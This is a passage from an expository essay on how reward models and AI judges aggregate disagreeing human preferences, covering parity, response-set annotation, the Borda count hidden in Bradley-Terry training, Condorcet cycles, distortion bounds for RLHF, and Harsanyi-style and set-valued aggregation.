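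Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in presentation. By that definition, many people had no preference between the programmes. Regan could reply that they had one and that at least one of the methods measured it badly. Either way, a dataset made only of choices would have recorded the 48% but not the 12%. A test by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer relies less on inconsistency. It counts two options as incomparable for someone who will pay a small price to postpone the decision. Someone who found the options exactly equal would have no reason to pay.

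### Chang's proposal for AI design

Chang thinks current AI systems misrepresent values in two ways. They pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about, as when Amazon's recruitment system looked for applicants who resembled past hires and marked down women. They also allow only better, worse and equal as relations between comparable options. Her "Parity Framework" would have machines process information about values directly, use separate algorithms for different kinds of choice, and recognise parity as a fourth relation.

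Her main example is a hiring system that compares candidates on several criteria and finds that two candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and works better in a team. The system flags the case as hard and passes it to the hiring committee. The committee can commit to productivity as something the firm stands for. The system then raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead, leaves its earlier rankings alone, and applies the new weight to later candidates. Or the committee can "drift", choosing Arun without making such a commitment, in which case the system records the choice but still treats the pair as hard.

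Chang insists that the committee must actually commit. Even a perfect prediction of what it would commit to is no substitute, because in her view committing gives new value to an option. If the system wrongly treated the committee as having committed to productivity, it would stop flagging some cases that are still hard for the committee and start flagging others that are easy.

Bryce Goodman, a philosopher and AI scientist, also accepts parity but draws the opposite lesson, that AI should stay out of areas with hard cases. Anders Herlitz objects to Chang's account of choice. In that account, a person first considers the reasons she is given and then, if they leave options on a par, creates further reasons by committing to one option. Herlitz argues that such two-step models break the plausible rule that an option that is acceptable among many should stay acceptable when some of the others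 are removed.

In the career example, when L, L+ and M are all available, the first step removes L because L+ beats it. If the person's commitments favour M over L+ but L over M, she chooses M from all three, but L when only L and M are available. She could also trade L+ for M and then M for L, ending up with a career plainly worse than the L+ she started with. Herlitz acknowledges that extra conditions on the second step might prevent this.

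Chang describes options on a par as very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A machine would need a boundary for that neighbourhood, which brings back the problem of sharp endpoints. The instruction to leave earlier rankings alone may also be impossible to follow. If the system had already labelled as on a par two other candidates whose scores matched Arun's and Bing's, it could not keep that label and also rank Arun first on the basis of the scores.

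Chang says the mathematics might be useful even if her philosophy is wrong, since a system with a fourth output could fit several explanations of hard choices. That seems right, and it means an annotation task can record that someone has no ranking without determining why.

### What forced choice leaves out

A forced choice requires an annotator to pick exactly one option, while a response set contains every option the annotator considers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call a rating indeterminate when more than one answer could be correct. This category is broader than value indeterminacy. An annotator asked whether a chatbot's answer is toxic may accept both "yes" and "no" because her values are unsettled, because "toxic" is vague, or because the context is missing.

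If 40 of 100 annotators pick "yes" on that question, at least three very different populations could have produced the result. In the table, 40% of those who accept both answers pick "yes" when they have to choose.

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept both | Pick "yes" | Consider "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Population 2 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 70 |
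| Population 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 100 |

A platform that removes an answer when at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label would keep it for population 1 and remove it for the other two. Adding annotators would only make the estimated 40% share of picks more precise. Reporting the full distribution of picks would not help either, because it is the same for all three populations.

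Forced choices don't show how likely someone who picked "no" is to also consider "yes" reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), calls this probability β. The share of people who consider "yes" reasonable is then 0.4 + 0.6β. In the three populations, β is 0, 0.5 and 1. The researchers prove that when a task offers fewer options than there are possible response sets, infinitely many patterns of response sets can fit the same forced choices. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

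### Choosing the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues examined whether this affects the choice of a judge, a language model that rates AI answers in place of people. Developers usually choose the model that agrees best with human forced choices. In the published experiments, nine commercial models completed 11 rating tasks in both formats, covering qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The researchers then checked how well each judge would perform in practical uses, such as deciding which answers to filter out or estimating how many had a certain property.

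The existing datasets contained no human response sets, so the researchers constructed response sets from the forced choices, using a range of values for β. They took this range from the models, whose β they could measure. The results therefore show how far the usual method would go wrong if people were indeterminate to a given degree, but the researchers did not measure how indeterminate people are.

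The models differed widely in how they resolved their own indeterminacy. When they rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. A judge can therefore agree with people about which ratings are reasonable and still score lower for picking a different one. Across the experiments, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an example from the README of the project's code repository, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

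In the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error. The usual method did not fail on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the same judge came first by both standards. When β for humans was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as the response-set measure.

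How much this matters therefore depends on the value of β for real annotators, and estimating it seems to take fairly little data. In the experiments, Guerdan and colleagues needed only about 100 items rated in both formats to recover most of the benefit. According to the README, response sets may be easier for people when there are two or three options, but harder when there are many.

A response set still does not show whether someone who accepts both A and B finds them equal or cannot rank them. To test this, researchers could use the small-improvement argument: correct a minor error in A, confirm that the annotator prefers the corrected version to the original, and ask her to compare it with B. If she prefers the corrected version to B, she may well have found A and B equal. If she still accepts both, she probably did not, although this alone would not show whether the reason is ignorance,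 vagueness, parity or incomparability.

### Training on imprecise labels

Better annotations are of little use if training turns them back into single numbers. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* proposes a training method that avoids this and tests it on image classification. Suppose 70% of annotators label a picture "cat". Ordinary training would use the exact vote shares as its target. The new method assumes only that the probability of "cat" is at least 70%, and lets the other 30% go to any label, including "cat".

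The classifier has two output layers on top of a shared network. For each picture, the pessimistic layer learns from the permitted distribution that makes its loss largest, which puts the free 30% on the label to which the layer assigns the lowest probability. The optimistic layer learns from the permitted distribution that makes its loss smallest, which puts the 30% on the label to which it assigns the highest probability. The two predictions and all mixtures of them form a credal set. The distance between the two predictions measures uncertainty, and a user who needs a single prediction can take their average.

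On a set of pictures with about 50 human labels each, the method classified 87.0% correctly, the same as a group of five separately trained networks. Its confidence differed from its real accuracy by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the group. When each set aside its most uncertain predictions, the two performed almost equally well. The gains were larger when the imprecise labels came from another neural network. On a task with 100 categories, the method's accuracy was 77.2%, compared with 73.1% for the best competing method.

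These tests don't show that the method would work for values, because each picture had a correct label to check the answer against. The method's way of building sets is also a poor fit for preference data. If 500 of 1,000 annotators firmly prefer A and 500 firmly prefer B, the rule breaks the tie and then allows one answer a share of anywhere from 50% to 100%, although the votes show that the share is close to 50%. If all 1,000 pick A, the set shrinks to a single point, even if they all considered B reasonable too. The rule calculates the set's width from how the votes split, and the annotators never reported a width themselves.

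Response sets could directly give the width of the interval. The lowest possible share for "yes" is the share of people who accept only "yes", and the highest also includes everyone who accepts both. That gives exactly 40% for population 1, 20% to 70% for population 2, and 0% to 100% for population 3. The training method can use any set of possible shares for which it can calculate the largest and smallest loss, and with two options these always occur at the ends of the interval.

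## What happens to disagreement when it is reduced to one score?

Most reward models still learn from forced choices, pooled across annotators who often disagree. Training gives each answer a single score, so it must resolve these disagreements somehow. Developers rarely choose the method, and the standard loss function defaults to a voting rule that is more than two centuries old.

### The voting rule inside the loss

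Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which takes its name from the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer:

B(y) = the average of P(y preferred to z) over all other answers z

The proof depends on how training with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts scores. Training raises an answer's score if the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score if the model predicts too many, until the predicted average win rate equals the observed one. A higher score always gives a higher predicted average, so the scores must be in the same order as the observed averages. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who had it before Bradley and Terry.

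The theorem assumes that each answer has its own freely adjustable score, that comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, and that data is unlimited. It holds even when annotators disagree with each other or contradict themselves.

### The Pell Grant example in numbers

With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. A majority vote is enough to make the college-admissions chatbot in the example learn to leave out the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of the users might have high incomes. They give no utilities, so the ones below are invented.

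| | Share of users | Answer mentions the grant | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 5 | 6 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 1 |
| Average value | | 6 | 5 |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, because most students lose one point and the rest gain nine. But leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting scores rank the answer that is worse on average higher, by the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4.

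Now suppose low-income students gain only two points from hearing about the grant. Leaving it out is then better on average, so the reward model's ranking is correct. But the comparisons are the same as before, because each student still prefers the same answer. Mentioning the grant is better on average only if low-income students gain more than four points from it, and the comparisons don't show whether they do.

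Siththaranjan and colleagues turned this into an impossibility result. Suppose everyone values answer A at 0. In one population, half the people value answer B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, however many comparisons the developers collect. Any method that learns only from these comparisons must rank the answers the same way for both populations, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The paper also proposes distributional reward models, but these learn from the same comparisons, so the averages of their distributions have the same limitation.

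The learned ranking is guaranteed to match average utility if people's values scatter around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. This condition fails for the Pell Grant because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about, say, essay deadlines.

The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with a percentile, the share of answers that person likes less. Someone's favourite answer gets the same credit whether it changed their life or was marginally better than the next one. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't regard this as purely a defect, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

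### How a third answer changes the order of the first two

It would be natural to blame the majority for all this. But the learned ranking can depart from average utility even when the majority favours the more valuable answer in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it with an example of three answers:

| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
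| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. B loses to A but beats C by 90% to 10%, which lifts B's average win rate above A's. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A has more than twice B's average value and would win a direct vote. Without C in the data, A would rank first.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptance over deep support. It helps compromise answers, and critics of the Borda count have long complained that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

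Adding near-duplicate answers can also change the ranking. If we add two paraphrases of B that everyone values as much as B, B's count falls to 0.575, because its wins over C now make up a smaller part of its average. A returns to first place at 0.60, though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues report a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are close to many others, but somebody must still decide when two answers count as close.

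Data cleaning can also change which answer ranks first. Many developers reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of their pairs they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example, A wins both of its pairs and comes first.

### An incentive to misreport

Annotators can exploit the Borda count by lying about answers they care little about. In the table, the 60% who love A also prefer B to C. If slightly more than one in six of them claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C drops below 80%, its Borda count drops below 0.60, and A takes first place. Those annotators then get an answer they value at 10 instead of one they value at 3.

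To do this deliberately, they would need some idea of how everyone else was voting, and a paid annotator may have no stake in the result. The danger seems greater when the people giving feedback will also use the system.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules under which nobody gains by lying, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Random dictatorship draws a person at random and follows that person's preferences, so people could only hurt themselves by lying. Another rule holds a separate vote on each decision the system will face and uses only the direction of each person's preference, so exaggeration has no effect. Both rules remove the incentive to lie by giving up information about how strongly people feel, which the Pell Grant comparisons also lack.

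### Preferences that go round in a circle

Some patterns of disagreement don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers as follows:

- Group 1 prefers X to Y, and Y to Z.
- Group 2 prefers Y to Z, and Z to X.
- Group 3 prefers Z to X, and X to Y.

Even when each person's preferences are consistent, two thirds of people can prefer X to Y, two thirds can prefer Y to Z, and two thirds can prefer Z to X. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the 1780s.

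Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same pattern of votes to show what goes wrong in a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 2/3 corresponds to a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69. To fit all three comparisons, the model would need

(r(X) − r(Y)) + (r(Y) − r(Z)) + (r(Z) − r(X)) = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08

The left-hand side is always zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The model does best by giving all three answers the same score and predicting 50–50 for every pair, as it would for people who can't rank them. This raises the average loss only slightly, from 0.64 with perfect predictions to 0.69, so a developer looking at the overall loss could easily miss the problem.

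### Richer representations

A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and calculates a score from that list. Two answers with the same representation must therefore get the same score. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as identical, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no scores could fit, even for answers the model can tell apart.

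In the three-answer cycle, the type of loss depends on the representation. If the representation can't distinguish X from Z, the shares it can still represent all average out to 50–50. Equal scores fit those shares perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the avoidable loss is embedding loss. If the representation separates all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the shares now include the cycle, which no set of scores can fit, so all the avoidable loss is agreement cost.

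Dong and colleagues tested this on synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. They represented the real items with pretrained language encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

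A richer representation that keeps every old distinction can always reproduce the old scores, so the best achievable fit can't get worse. In the cycle example, the total is the same in both cases. Where the total rose in the experiments, imperfect fitting of the scores must have contributed. The results do establish that a better encoder can't remove this kind of disagreement and will make more of it visible.

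When the scores of different answers depend on shared features, scoring can even reverse a unanimous preference. If everyone strictly prefers one answer to another, the group's ranking should place it higher, a requirement economists call the weak Pareto condition. The Borda count satisfies this condition, but Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models which score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can violate it. The same weights must serve every comparison, and the weights that best fit the more influential comparisons may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees. Dong and colleagues cite later work showing that suitably reweighting the loss restores the condition.

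### How much welfare can be lost?

The impossibility result shows that a reward model can get the ranking wrong, but a wrong ranking might reduce average utility very little. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that average utility could be as low as a fifth of what was possible.

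In this model, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between their values multiplied by a number β. People pick the answer they value more more reliably when β is higher. If β is 10, someone who values answer x 0.1 more than answer y picks x 73% of the time, and someone who values x 1 more than y picks it almost always.

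This noise could in principle help, because people waver more when they care less, so the vote shares carry some information about intensity. But the curve flattens out as preferences get stronger. For example, with β still at 10, suppose that 4.8% of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group cares 100 times as much, but its choices depart from 50–50 only 20 times as far. With these group sizes, the overall vote splits evenly between every pair of answers. A's average value is five times that of any other answer, but if each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish A from the rest.

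Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2 when each person gives one comparison. They then compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that gets at least half the votes against any other mixture. For the cycle above, it would give each of the three answers a third of the time.

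| | No limit on how far training moves the language model | The language model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β for large β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |

For β = 10, the best possible guarantee is a factor of 5, and the upper limit for unrestricted RLHF is a factor of 25. The same limits apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes.

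The exponential result matters most because developers normally penalise a language model for moving far from the reference model, the version they started with. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers. With β = 10, for example, two people in 10,000 could value B at 1 and the other answers at 0, while everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. C is clearly the best answer, but the reference model almost never writes it, so the practical choice is between A and B. A is worth 0.1 on average and B only 0.0002.

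Suppose C now appears in the comparison data 25,000 times as often as A or B. Both nearly always lose to C, but B loses very slightly less often because a few people strongly favor it. Comparisons with C far outnumber those between A and B, so the reward model fits them more closely and gives B the higher score. The language model then learns to write B, and people get about one five-hundredth of the value that A would have given them.

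### The reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such disasters come from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model, not from RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a set range. In what they call a representative regime, its distortion is of order β × M, up to logarithmic factors. M bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the reference model's output, so a 25,000-fold mismatch would contribute a factor of only about 10.

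When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best any method can do up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left the matching case open, so the papers don't contradict each other. Both papers make the same assumptions about how people choose and evaluate methods by average utility.

Which result applies to a real system depends on where its comparisons come from. If developers draw the candidate answers from the same model they are about to train, the answers should closely match what that model tends to write. The match will be worse if they reuse an old dataset or collect answers from many different models. This is in tension with the evidence on preference datasets, because projects such as Community Alignment deliberately include answers that the reference model would seldom write.

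*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* claims in its lay summary that when the distributions match, RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. That is more optimistic than the theorem, since a distortion of order β can still be large. However, distortion describes the worst possible population, and the loss in real populations may be much smaller. Neither result measures how much welfare is lost with current chatbots.

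### Would an interval do better?

All this is strong evidence against reading a reward model's score as the average value people place on an answer. The score comes from a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose, and it can depend on which other answers were in the dataset.

But replacing the score with an interval would not supply the missing information. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10 and a developer knows only that 80% of students prefer the answer without the Pell Grant. The average advantage of mentioning the grant could be almost anything between −8 and 2. This interval accurately reflects what the developer knows, and it would have shown the developer that the majority might be wrong. However, such an interval includes zero whenever even one person dissents. If 999 people in 1,000 preferred one answer, the range for the other answer's average advantage would still run from −9.99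 to 0.01. A system that waited for the interval to exclude zero would almost never reach a decision.

Asking better questions would help more, and the results could still be a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report their utilities directly, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average utility of each answer. That condition is hard to meet, since one person's 7 may be another's 9. Halpern and colleagues describe less ambitious options. Under fairly mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what types of people there are and how common each type is. How long someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

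Nash learning improves the worst case without reporting any ambiguity. If 520 people in 1,000 prefer A to B and there are no other options, it always returns A, as does best-of-N sampling with a reward model.

Intervals don't show the cycle either. If each group scores its favourite answer 3, its second choice 2 and its last choice 1, then X, Y and Z all have the same interval, from 1 to 3. A reader would see a three-way tie, as with the single scores. To preserve the cycle, the system would have to keep the three groups' score functions, because only they record which scores came from the same group.

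## Can a group's values be kept as a set instead of averaged?

Keeping a separate score function for each group of people preserves disagreements that a single score hides, but it leaves a developer with several functions and one decision to make. Averaging the functions would solve this, and there is a famous argument for doing so. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all rank risky options by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. He assumed that the group ranks options in the same way, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group respects unanimity: it prefers an option if everyone does, and is indifferent if everyone is. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' functions:

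U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

No weight can be negative, and adding a constant to U would not change any ranking.

If two options give each member the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's value for an option can therefore depend only on its members' expected utilities. A fair coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two, both to each member and to the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant, is consistent with this in every case. The group must also respect unanimous preferences, which rules out negative weights.

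The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Since a utility function has no natural unit, choosing weights means deciding how one person's gain compares with another's. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also mentions a doubt that the sum measures total well-being, because a utility function that represents someone's choices between risks may not measure how well off they are. The weights in Halpern and colleagues' collections of reward functions don't help compare people's gains, because they only make the collection match the annotators' vote shares.

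If nobody can justify particular weights, the group can keep all the weighted sums. These work like the set of utility functions for one person's incomplete preferences, where A is better than B only if every function agrees. When comparing two options, the set can contain the sums or only the members' own functions without changing the result, since any sum with positive weights agrees with a unanimous preference. The choice of set can matter with three options. Suppose one member values A at 10, B at 0 and C at 6, while another values A at 0, B at 10 and C at 6. C is neither member's favourite, but it is the best option under equal weights, so only a set that includes the weighted sums would allow this compromise.

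### Dick and Jane

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to assign the same probabilities, but people who disagree about values often disagree about facts too. In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish worked out what happens when two people differ in both values and probabilities.

In their example, Dick and Jane agree on which reward is worst (utility 0) and which is best (utility 1). A third reward, r, has a utility of 0.1 for Dick and 0.4 for Jane. Dick gives an event E a probability of 0.1, and Jane gives it 0.3. An obvious compromise would be to average each pair of numbers, giving E a probability of 0.2 and r a utility of 0.25.

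In an invented example, they choose between a bet and a ticket. If E happens, the bet gives a 40% chance of the best prize and a 50% chance of r. If E doesn't happen, it gives the worst prize. The ticket gives a 44% chance of r whether or not E happens. Any remaining chance in either option goes to the worst prize.

| | Probability of E | Utility of r | Value of the bet | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
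| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| The average of the two | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Dick's probability with Jane's utility | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.176 |

Dick and Jane both prefer the bet, but a group that used their averages would take the ticket.

Other compromises fail as well. Write p for the probability of E and u for the utility of r. If the ticket's chance of r rises to 45%, Dick and Jane both become exactly indifferent between it and the bet:

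p(0.4 + 0.5u) = 0.45u

They are also both indifferent between getting the best prize if E happens and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of r and a 1/30 chance of the best prize:

p = 2u/3 + 1/30

Any acceptable compromise must also be indifferent in both cases. If it ranked one option lower, a small enough improvement to that option would make Dick and Jane both strictly prefer it, while the compromise would still rank it lower. Combining the two equations gives 10u² − 5u + 0.4 = 0, whose only solutions are u = 0.1 and u = 0.4. The corresponding values of p are 0.1 and 0.3, so the only acceptable options are Dick's view and Jane's view.

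Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that this is true of any two people who differ in both probabilities and utilities, as long as they agree that one prize is better than another. In a 1991 sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, they let the value of a prize depend on which event occurs, and found that compromises exist only under very restrictive conditions.

A set avoids the problem if it contains Dick's probability and utility as one pair and Jane's as another. Both pairs favour the bet, so the group does too. Adding the average of the two pairs to the set would remove that shared preference, though under Harsanyi's assumptions adding the average would be harmless for a comparison of two options.

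### Separate sets for beliefs and values

The philosopher Isaac Levi wanted agents to keep conflicts open when they have no good reason to settle them. His decision theory uses a set of probabilities and a set of utility functions, and it permits an option if at least one pairing of the two makes it the best available. Other considerations, such as the worst possible outcome, can then decide among the permitted options. In his book *Hard Choices*, Levi calls an act that is rational in this way "admissible", though it need not be optimal.

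Because the sets are separate, Dick's probability can be paired with Jane's utility. Nobody holds this combination, but it makes the ticket worth 0.176 and the bet only 0.060. Levi's rule therefore permits the ticket, which Dick and Jane both reject.

Levi's rule looks less bad once we ask why Dick and Jane agree. Jane prefers the bet only because she thinks E has a 30% chance. If she accepted Dick's figure of 10%, she would prefer the ticket. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, where people agree about what to do because their disagreements about facts and about values happen to cancel out.

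The standard example is a duel. *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2017) describes two gentlemen who each value winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 and wants to fight. They can't both be right, and the loser's loss will be five times the winner's gain. It seems reasonable for society to forbid the duel even though both men want it.

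Ceron and Vergopoulos also give an example in which overriding a unanimous preference is less attractive. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years at university for whichever child does better in the next school test. Each child thinks they have a one-third chance of winning, so each expects 8/3 years from the contest and prefers the guaranteed three. The contest produces eight years of study in total and the equal split produces six, so a planner who adds up the years would choose the contest against the wishes of both children.

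The same issue can arise with annotators. Suppose two of them prefer an answer that recommends surgery, one because she thinks the operation usually works and the other because he doesn't mind a long recovery. A developer who wants to correct mistaken medical beliefs needs to separate them from values, as Levi does, but one who wants to respect the annotators' shared verdict should keep each person's beliefs and values together.

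A group can still behave like a single rational agent if it is willing to override some unanimous preferences. Dietrich proves that it must then use an ordinary average for utilities but a geometric average for probabilities, which multiplies them together and takes a root. With an ordinary average of probabilities, the result can depend on whether the group averages before or after updating on new information. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the average probability that gentleman 1 is stronger starts at 0.5. Then both men learn that gentleman 2 doesn't have a superior weapon. If the group updates its average, the probability rises to 0.83, but if each man updates his own probability first, the average is 0.72. The geometric average gives 0.80 in either order. Keeping a set of separate views also avoids the problem, since each view can be updated on its own.

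### Unanimity behind overlapping intervals

Plain intervals can also fail to rule out an option that everyone rejects, just as they did not show that A beat C in the example of candour and kindness. Suppose two groups of equal size score two answers, with no uncertainty about facts, so that any agreement between them can't be dismissed as spurious unanimity. The table shows two populations that would produce the same intervals.

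| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Interval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1, answer A | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| Population 1, answer B | 1 | 7 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| Population 2, answer A | 2 | 8 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| Population 2, answer B | 7 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 4 |

Everyone in population 1 prefers A by one point. In population 2, group 1 prefers B by five points and group 2 prefers A by seven.

The point estimate does better than the intervals in population 1, because an average with positive weights never reverses a unanimous preference. But it also ranks A first in population 2, and doesn't show that half the people object.

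The set of two score functions distinguishes the populations, because both functions rank A higher in population 1 but disagree in population 2. A developer who wants to report intervals could get a similar result by giving the interval for the difference between the answers' scores, which is exactly 1 in population 1 and runs from −5 to 7 in population 2. This becomes awkward with more answers, because sixteen answers have 120 pairwise differences, while two score functions need only 32 numbers.

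### How exact do the weights have to be?

If a group allows every set of non-negative weights, a single dissenter is again enough to leave two options unranked. Economists call the resulting ranking the Pareto order. It is a partial order, meaning it ranks some pairs of options and leaves others open. If the group instead allows only one exact set of weights, every pair is ranked.

In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Amartya Sen (1970) developed a continuum of positions between not comparing people's gains at all and comparing them exactly, to capture judgements that need only a partial comparison. His best-known example is the burning of Rome. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says that we can accept that the Emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put everyone's utilities on one exact scale.

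For example, Nero could gain 1,000 units on his own scale from the fire while a million other Romans each lose one unit on theirs. The fire would then be an improvement only if one of his units counted more than 1,000 times as much as one of theirs. We can reject a ratio that high without knowing the correct one.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describes Sen's model as a weighted sum whose weights can lie anywhere in a limited region. The model ranks more pairs of options when the region is narrower. In the Pell Grant example, with the utilities invented earlier, leaving the grant out gives one point to each high-income student (80% of students), and mentioning it gives nine points to each low-income student (20%). Let w be the weight of a low-income student's point relative to a high-income student's. The average advantage of mentioning the grant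 is then −0.8 + 1.8w.

| Permitted values of w | Average advantage of mentioning the grant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | above −0.8, with no upper limit | undecided |
| 1/4 to 4 | −0.35 to 6.4 | undecided |
| 1/2 to 2 | 0.1 to 2.8 | mention it |
| Exactly 1 | 1.0 | mention it |

Because the result changes at w = 4/9, knowing that a low-income student's point counts at least half as much as a high-income student's (w ≥ 1/2) is enough to determine the result, even without an exact value for w. But a developer would still have to find out how strongly each group feels and justify the limits on w.

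Many economists used to think such limits could not be justified. Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 theorem founded modern social choice theory, wrote that comparing different people's utilities has no meaning. He proved that, without such comparisons, no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as having no dictator. Sen points out that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't remove this impossibility if we still can't compare people. Rough comparisons do remove it, and even knowing only who is better off than whom is enough.

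Pivato argues that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone who saves money or goes back to university is comparing the well-being of their present self with that of a future self who may have quite different tastes. Pivato also thinks that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Rough comparisons won't settle close cases, such as which of two people in similar circumstances is happier.

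Disagreement about fairness can also leave a group's ranking incomplete. In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) consider people who disagree about how much inequality matters, for example in the response to a pandemic. Following Sen, they argue that a partial order can still lead to practical solutions when people don't fully agree.

### Ranges of probability

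Sen leaves the weights open. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, instead allow each person a range of probabilities. By their definition, someone unambiguously prefers one policy to another if the first has the higher expected utility under every probability in that person's range.

Their example is a European climate policy. The French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, while the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. If the European Commission wants to respect every unambiguous preference the two governments share, and give weight to both, it may use only the probabilities that both consider plausible, from 40% to 50%, which is a narrower range than either government's.

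This gives a lot of power to anyone who reports an exact number. If the British government said exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45% or give British interests no weight. If both governments gave exact but different figures, it would have to ignore one of them. This is the Dick and Jane problem again. Danan and colleagues prove that giving the group a range of probabilities does not solve it if the group has only one utility function.

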